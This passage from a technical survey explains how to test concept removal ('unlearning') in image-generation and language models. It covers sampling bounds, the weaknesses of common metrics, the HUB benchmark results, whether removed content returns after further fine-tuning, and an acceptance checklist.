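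These methods included a penalty on distance from the previous round's model, training only the most important weights, and merging. For merging, Lee and colleagues removed each concept separately from the original model, kept only the largest weight changes from each run, and averaged them. Merging preserved other concepts best overall of these methods. However, removal has a sudden threshold, so averaging can shrink the change for one concept until that concept returns. Lee and colleagues did not report using a penalty on distance from the original weights.

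All these methods protected unrelated concepts better than similar ones. After one style was removed, the model was worst at styles whose names had similar representations in the text encoder, the network that turns prompts into numbers. Lee and colleagues therefore used gradient projection in the layers where the prompt enters. They used a language model to list related concepts to keep, then removed the directions corresponding to those concepts' names from each update. This requires no images of those concepts. Projection retained similar concepts best for styles and objects, but merging did better for celebrities on SDXL. For practical use, they recommend combining projection with training only the most important weights.

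Later experiments had mixed results. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) removed artists' styles in sequence and reports that erased styles never reappeared and that other styles and subjects survived, but it supports this only with sample pictures. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) tested longer sequences, including the removal of 48 memorised images one after another from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Plain gradient ascent made the outputs least similar to the memorised images, but its success rate was zero because it ruined the pictures. The paper's own method, which adds a form of regularisation, succeeded more often than its closest rival and kept better image quality.

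*Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) requires each new model to behave like the previous one on prompts not targeted for unlearning, but compares only general image quality with the original model. If each round may lose 1 per cent of the previous model's accuracy, 20 rounds can lose 18 per cent of the original's without any round exceeding that limit. An operator should therefore also compare each model's other abilities with the original's.

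For language models, Luo and colleagues' weight penalty helped over five successive tasks, but those tasks taught new abilities instead of removing outputs.

If enough computing power is available, the safest approach is probably to keep the original model and all the labels, and to fine-tune the original again using everything flagged so far. In Lee and colleagues' test with six concepts, restarting after every request would have taken 5,600 steps, compared with 2,100 for removing the concepts in sequence. Waiting and removing all six together also took 2,100 steps, so an operator can avoid the extra steps by collecting requests into batches and using a filter in the meantime.

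## Testing that the flagged outputs are gone and the rest is intact

Removal and preservation need separate tests with separate pass marks, because a combined score can be nearly the same for very different results. Patel and colleagues' harmonic mean for removing Angelina Jolie is 49.6 for the unaltered DreamShaper-V8-LCM and 49.4 for SafetyDPO at β = 250, which removed her completely. A team that has to remove her would reject the unaltered model but might accept the SafetyDPO one.

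### Counting the flagged outputs that remain

The usual removal score is the percentage reduction,

100 × (n0 − n1) / n0

where n0 and n1 are the numbers of flagged outputs in equally large samples from the original and fine-tuned models. If the count falls from 750 to 45 in 15,000 samples, the reduction is 94 per cent. But 45 in 15,000 is 0.3 per cent, so the model would still produce about 3,000 unwanted outputs per million. A model that started with a tenth as many flagged outputs and had the same reduction would produce only 300 per million. The remaining rate matters more to users than the reduction.

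Both figures depend on the prompts. CePU reduced nudity detections in DreamShaper-V8-LCM by 96 per cent across six sets of prompts, but the reduction was 99.5 per cent on one set (from 744 to 4) and 93 per cent on another (from 968 to 69). A team should report the rate for each set, starting with prompts that resemble ordinary use.

A test that finds no flagged outputs only puts an upper bound on their rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np). This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. Finding none in 3,000 samples gives a bound of one in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million samples with no flagged outputs.

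| Flagged outputs found | Upper bound, 3,000 samples | Upper bound, 15,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 0.07% |
| 45 | 1.9% | 0.38% |

The samples have to be independent. Ten images from each of 300 prompts make 3,000 images, but if a few prompts always produce the unwanted output and the rest never do, the test effectively has only 300 samples, and the bound on the share of bad prompts is 1 per cent. Generating one image from each of 3,000 prompts is a better test with the same number of images.

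Detector errors also affect these estimates. If the detector recognises only 80 per cent of unwanted outputs, finding none in 3,000 samples gives an upper bound of 0.125 per cent on their rate. If it wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of clean images, it will flag about 45 in 15,000 even after perfect removal. Reviewing those 45 by eye is well worth doing, since it takes about four minutes at five seconds each.

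Testing many versions of a model weakens the bound. A model that produces flagged outputs at a true rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 3,000-sample test, meaning that none of the samples is flagged. If a team tests ten such models, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. The team should choose a version first and then test it on new samples.

### What the preservation scores measure

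FID passes two sets of images through a network trained to recognise objects, then compares the averages and spreads of about 2,000 features. For one feature, with means m1 and m2 and standard deviations s1 and s2, the score would be

(m1 − m2)² + (s1 − s2)²

Losing a small group barely affects this score. Suppose 2 per cent of faces are one point higher than the rest on a feature whose standard deviation is otherwise 1. Losing all those faces adds about 0.0005 to the score. Shifting every face by 0.1 on that feature, as a slight change of lighting might, adds 0.01, 20 times as much.

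FID also depends on the choice of reference images. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calculates it separately against real photographs and the original model's own pictures. Against photographs, the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored 13.20. The score was 13.31 after removal with MACE, which combines a direct edit of the weights with fine-tuning, and 13.57 after Concept Ablation. Against the original's pictures, MACE scored 4.56 and Concept Ablation 3.20. MACE therefore looks closer to the original on the first measure but further from it on the second, which is the better measure of drift. Two separate batches from the same model don't score exactly zero, so a team should measure that baseline too.

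*Precision* is the share of generated images that lie close to a reference image in a network's feature space, and *recall* is the share of reference images that lie close to a generated one. Recall can detect that a kind of image has disappeared, but neither score measures how common each kind is. If the share of women among generated faces fell from 60 to 30 per cent, every kind of face would still have close neighbours, and both scores could stay the same.

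Scores for how well an image matches its prompt, such as the CLIP score, don't measure variety. A model that draws the same dog every time can still score well on "a dog". The average visual difference between the pictures the two models make from the same prompt and random seed is far more sensitive to change, and is usually measured with a score called LPIPS. In Patel and colleagues' tests on SD-Turbo, Concept Ablation left the CLIP score almost unchanged (0.3132 before, 0.3127 after), but its LPIPS was 0.34, one of the largest in the comparison. LPIPS doesn't measure quality, so the new pictures may have been just as good as the old ones.

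LPIPS is also only as good as its prompts. When Patel and colleagues removed Jolie, they measured LPIPS on prompts that named no celebrity.

| Method | LPIPS | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 68.0% |
| DUO, β = 250 | 0.035 | 26.2% |
| One version of ESD | 0.203 | 0.4% |
| SAFREE, which doesn't change the weights | 0.258 | 44.9% |

DUO changed ordinary pictures very little but lost most of the other celebrities. SAFREE changed ordinary pictures the most but kept more of the other celebrities than DUO or ESD. The ESD version had a moderate LPIPS score, but a classifier recognised the other celebrities in only one of 256 images.

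For language models, the usual preservation tests are benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Multiple-choice benchmarks only test whether the model can pick the right answer, so its prose may get worse without lowering its score. Small losses are also hard to detect, because an accuracy of 70 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models question by question helps. If 30 answers changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the net loss of one point could easily be chance, but the 50 changed answers are worth reading.

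Removal scores for text need a check on fluency as well, since even Li and colleagues' model that kept repeating "always" got perfect ones.

### Losses that an average hides

An average over many features can hide a large change in one. If a team checks 20 facial features after removing fringes and finds 19 as common as before but 40 per cent fewer women, the average change is only 2 per cent. A similar shift occurred when Tiwary and colleagues extrapolated the weights away from fringes and the generator drew more men. Its FID was 11.54, against 11.16 for their full method, which they say left other features as they were. The difference in FID alone would not have shown that the first generator drew fewer women.

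Tiwary and colleagues therefore also count other features in 15,000 faces from each generator. The right comparison is with the original model's faces *without* fringes, because even perfect removal of fringes can change the other counts, just as removing hats lowered the share of men in the earlier example.

Some changes are too slight to list beforehand. *UNO* (2025) shows pairs of celebrity faces generated before and after unlearning, and in many of them the second face has a slightly larger smile. The paper connects this with women's tendency to smile more than men in photographs. Comparing pairs from the same latent code, as Moon and colleagues also did for glasses, is a good way to find such changes.

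For models that take prompts, *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss of harmless things that usually appear with the removed concept. The paper reports that several methods for removing nudity also stopped the model from drawing people when the prompt was "A person". Removing Van Gogh's style also removed stars, and removing the tench also removed fresh water. FID and the CLIP score don't measure these losses.

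Their own score uses one such word, "person" for example, and 80 unrelated object names. The model generates pictures from prompts containing the word, and the score is the share of pictures for which CLIP ranks that word first among the 81. Guessing would score about 1 per cent. Across methods and concepts, the score correlated at 0.905 with counts made by people. The two disagreed most clearly on a model that still drew figures, but barely recognisable ones. People counted these figures and CLIP mostly didn't, which seems a point in the score's favour.

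The tests should include concepts that weren't used in the fine-tuning, as *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* argues. A method that trains on "dog" to protect it will probably preserve the model's ability to generate dogs, but that is little evidence that the model can still generate wolves.

### Comparing with a retrained model

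Researchers often treat a model retrained without the unwanted data as the standard to match. Tiwary and colleagues measured FID against a generator retrained without fringes, and extrapolation scored 11.02 while their full method scored 7.94. This gap was much wider than on ordinary FID. The wider gap may be due to the missing women, though extrapolation also damaged the images in other ways.

Operators can rarely make this comparison, because few have the money or data to retrain, and a team that had a good retrained model could release it instead. Retrained models also vary between runs. When Tiwary and colleagues retrained a generator three times without eyeglasses, the FID had a standard deviation of 0.77, so an FID difference smaller than that from a single retrained generator means little.

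As a practical substitute, a team can generate a sample from the original model and remove the outputs that reviewers flag. If the reviewers make no mistakes, what remains is a sample from the ideal distribution described at the start. The team can use it as the reference set for FID, precision, recall and the counts of other features. It also works for flaws, such as blurred images, that retraining might not remove.

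### When one classifier labels and scores

Using the same classifier to label outputs for fine-tuning and to measure the result, as Tiwary and colleagues did, can make removal look better than it is. Suppose a sample contains 100 hats and the classifier recognises 80, missing the 20 woolly ones. Fine-tuning on its labels removes 76 of the 80 and none of the woolly hats. The classifier's count falls from 80 to 4, a 95 per cent reduction, while the true count falls from 100 to 24, a 76 per cent reduction. The true reduction could be even smaller, because the woolly hats went into the accepted set and the generator trained on them as good examples.

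False alarms can inflate the score too, as they may have done in Tiwary and colleagues' results for eyeglasses.

A second classifier helps if it makes different mistakes, so it should have different training data as well as a different design. Two networks trained on the same labels will probably both miss the woolly hats. People who took no part in the original labelling are a better check. They should see images from both models mixed together, without knowing which model made which, including some that the classifier passed as well as those it flagged. At five seconds each, 3,000 images take one person a little over four hours. Raters make mistakes too, and having two people review each image gives some idea of how many.

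Preservation scores can be circular in the same way. Kim and colleagues use CLIP both to choose which words to protect during removal and to score whether the model still draws the kinds of things those words name. Their human counts are therefore more convincing evidence that the method works.

### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

Moon, Lee and colleagues released the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB) in 2024 and published it at a computer-vision conference in 2025. Most earlier methods had been tested on 1 to 50 prompts per concept, except in tests of unsafe content. HUB uses 16,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten characters such as Pikachu, and three kinds of unsafe content. For each concept, a language model wrote 10,000 prompts in English. Another 5,000 are translations into five languages, and 1,000 are adversarial.

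The benchmark has 15 tasks under six headings:

- *Faithfulness* covers how often the removed concept still appears, and image quality.
- *Alignment* covers how well pictures match their prompts, including whether the model still draws everything else in a prompt that names the removed concept.
- *Pinpoint-ness* is how often the model can still draw related things. For each removed concept, the researchers take the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to it and generate ten pictures of each.
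- The other three headings are robustness to other languages, robustness to attack, and the computing needed.

They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives averages over the four categories.

| Method | Removed concept drawn | Related concepts drawn | FID against photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.9% | 59.2% | 13.2 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 15.2 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 14.5 |
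| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 15.3 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 13.1% | 32.6 |
| SLD | 22.8% | 50.2% | 16.6 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 13.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 52.8% | 14.2 |

No method did well on everything. The four methods that removed the most also reduced the model's ability to draw related things by about half or more. FID rose by only about one to two points for three of them, so a team that tested only removal and FID would have missed most of the damage.

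The problem is clearest with celebrities. All seven methods brought the rate for the removed celebrity below 9 per cent, so they would all pass a simple removal test. But ESD also reduced the rate for related concepts from 48 to 20 per cent, and Selective Amnesia reduced it to 10. Concept Ablation reduced it only to 43 per cent, but the removed celebrity still appeared in 12.8 per cent of pictures from translated prompts, compared with 2.2 per cent from English ones. A service with users in several countries would need to test translated prompts too.

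After the researchers removed Pikachu, some models could no longer draw a banana. They chose eight words to illustrate the effect, four for other cartoon characters and four for things that share Pikachu's colour or shape. The original model drew the right thing in 68 of 80 pictures, compared with 55 after removal with UCE and 8 after removal with Receler. Ten pictures per word are too few to conclude much about bananas alone, but the difference over all eight words is far too large to be chance.

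UCE, which uses a direct formula to rewrite some of the layers where the prompt enters the model, has the best average rank over all the tasks. It removes celebrities almost completely, leaving them in 0.1 per cent of pictures. But it lowered the rate of unsafe content only from 64.7 to 60.3 per cent, so an operator who chose it for its rank in order to remove violent pictures would have achieved almost nothing. It ranks so well partly because several tasks favour models that have changed little, and an unaltered model would do well on those.

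The results also depend on the test prompts. The original model produced unsafe content 33.9 per cent of the time on I2P, a prompt set that many papers use to test for it, and 64.7 per cent of the time on HUB's prompts. For Receler, the rates were 17.3 and 27.2 per cent. A rate measured on I2P may therefore be low mainly because the prompts are mild.

HUB also has weaknesses. For characters and styles, it uses a vision-language model to decide whether the removed concept is present, and that model was right on about 83 per cent of labelled pictures. The main results also give only one setting per method, although changing the penalty strength can move a method far along the trade-off, so some of the ranking may reflect how aggressively each method's developers had tuned it.

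### Later benchmarks and guarantees

*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that tests twelve techniques on the same model, usually Stable Diffusion 1.4, using nine measures. Five of the techniques fine-tune the model, two edit its weights directly and five intervene during generation. Testing them under the same conditions should make comparisons fairer, since papers often test rival methods under different ones. Other researchers can add techniques and measures without changing the core code, which HUB doesn't allow, and a public leaderboard compares all twelve techniques on nudity. But the library's basic removal test uses I2P, a set of prompts that HUB's researchers found too mild, and its developers haven't yet extended it beyond nudity and violence or to newer versions of Stable Diffusion.

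*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tests effects on neighbouring concepts and the leakage of attributes such as colour and material. It also tests narrower versions of the removed concept, because a model that no longer draws "car" might still draw a "red car". It doesn't cover fine-tuning methods, which it says may have side effects of their own. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticizes most benchmarks for still focusing on the strength of removal and providing little information about whether the model can draw things that look similar. HUB's results suggest this is the more serious gap.

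For language models, the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks include some of the same checks, but they test whether a model has forgotten facts and documents, so a team removing rudeness or flattery has to write its own tests, as OpenAI found after the GPT-4o update.

Even after a model passes all of these tests, unusual prompts can sometimes still elicit the removed content. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) presents a method that gives an upper bound on the probability of this happening, at a confidence level the user chooses. The method combines statistical sampling with a search for the worst case among inputs related to the concept. Tests on six removal methods showed that counting successful attacks can greatly underestimate what remains, so, as with the rule of three, a search that finds nothing does not prove that the content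 is gone.

### Whether removed outputs come back

Developers and users often fine-tune a model again for other purposes. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this brings removed outputs back. They applied seven removal methods to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned each resulting model on randomly chosen images of the same kind, excluding the removed content. After removing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often the removed content appeared in Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after this second fine-tuning.

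| Removal method | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| SHS | 8% → 89% | 40% → 99.9% | 40% → 85% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| SDD | 56% → 97% | 0% → 36% | – |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

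For the first three methods, the second training undid most of the removal. After MACE had removed ten celebrities, 20 training steps on 250 images were enough to bring some of them back. Some models also generated a removed object when prompted for a different one, such as a car in response to "airplane".

UCE was by far the most stable. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest this is because it directly maps the removed name to something more general, such as "a person". Its stability on unsafe content means little, though, because it had removed hardly any of that content in the first place. SalUn's result for objects means little for the same reason.

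Their explanation comes from a simplified, linear diffusion model. When the second training begins, the part of its gradient that points back towards the removed concept has a size of at least

2 · √(1 − α_t) · √γ

where α_t falls as the noise increases and γ measures how much the directions used in the new training overlap with those of the removed concept. They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. The bound doesn't quite support this, because γ is the *smallest* overlap of any direction in the new training. If just one of those directions is at right angles to the removed concept, γ is zero and the bound says nothing. The experiments are much stronger evidence than the theory.

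The new images were also somewhat related to the removed celebrities. Drawing other celebrities probably uses most of the same weights as drawing a removed one, so training on landscapes might have less effect. The test is still realistic, because people who fine-tune a portrait model usually use portraits.

A penalty on drift could plausibly make it easier for later training to restore the flagged outputs, because a small change to the model may be enough to bring them back. Suriyakumar and colleagues didn't test this, and their experiments cover only diffusion models. An easy way to check whether the outputs return is to fine-tune a copy of the finished model on ordinary data and repeat the removal test.

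### An acceptance checklist

The team should write down its thresholds before seeing any results, and a good score on one test shouldn't make up for failing another. The numbers below are examples, and a team removing something dangerous would want stricter removal thresholds.

| Test | Example threshold |
|---|---|
| Removal in ordinary use | No flagged output in 3,000 new samples, each from a different prompt or random seed |
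| Removal on prompts that used to produce flagged outputs | At most 1 in 1,000 samples, for an upper bound of about 0.5% |
| Independent check of the detector | New raters review every detection and find no flagged output in 1,000 samples that the detector passed |
| Related concepts | The model draws each of 20 listed concepts at least 90% as often as the original did, with 500 images per concept |
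| Shares of other features | Each share is within 3 percentage points of its share among the original model's accepted outputs |
| General image quality | FID against the original's accepted outputs is at most 2 points above the FID between two batches of those outputs |
| Language benchmarks | No single benchmark falls by more than 2 points, whatever the average does |
| Later training | The model still passes both removal tests after 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning |
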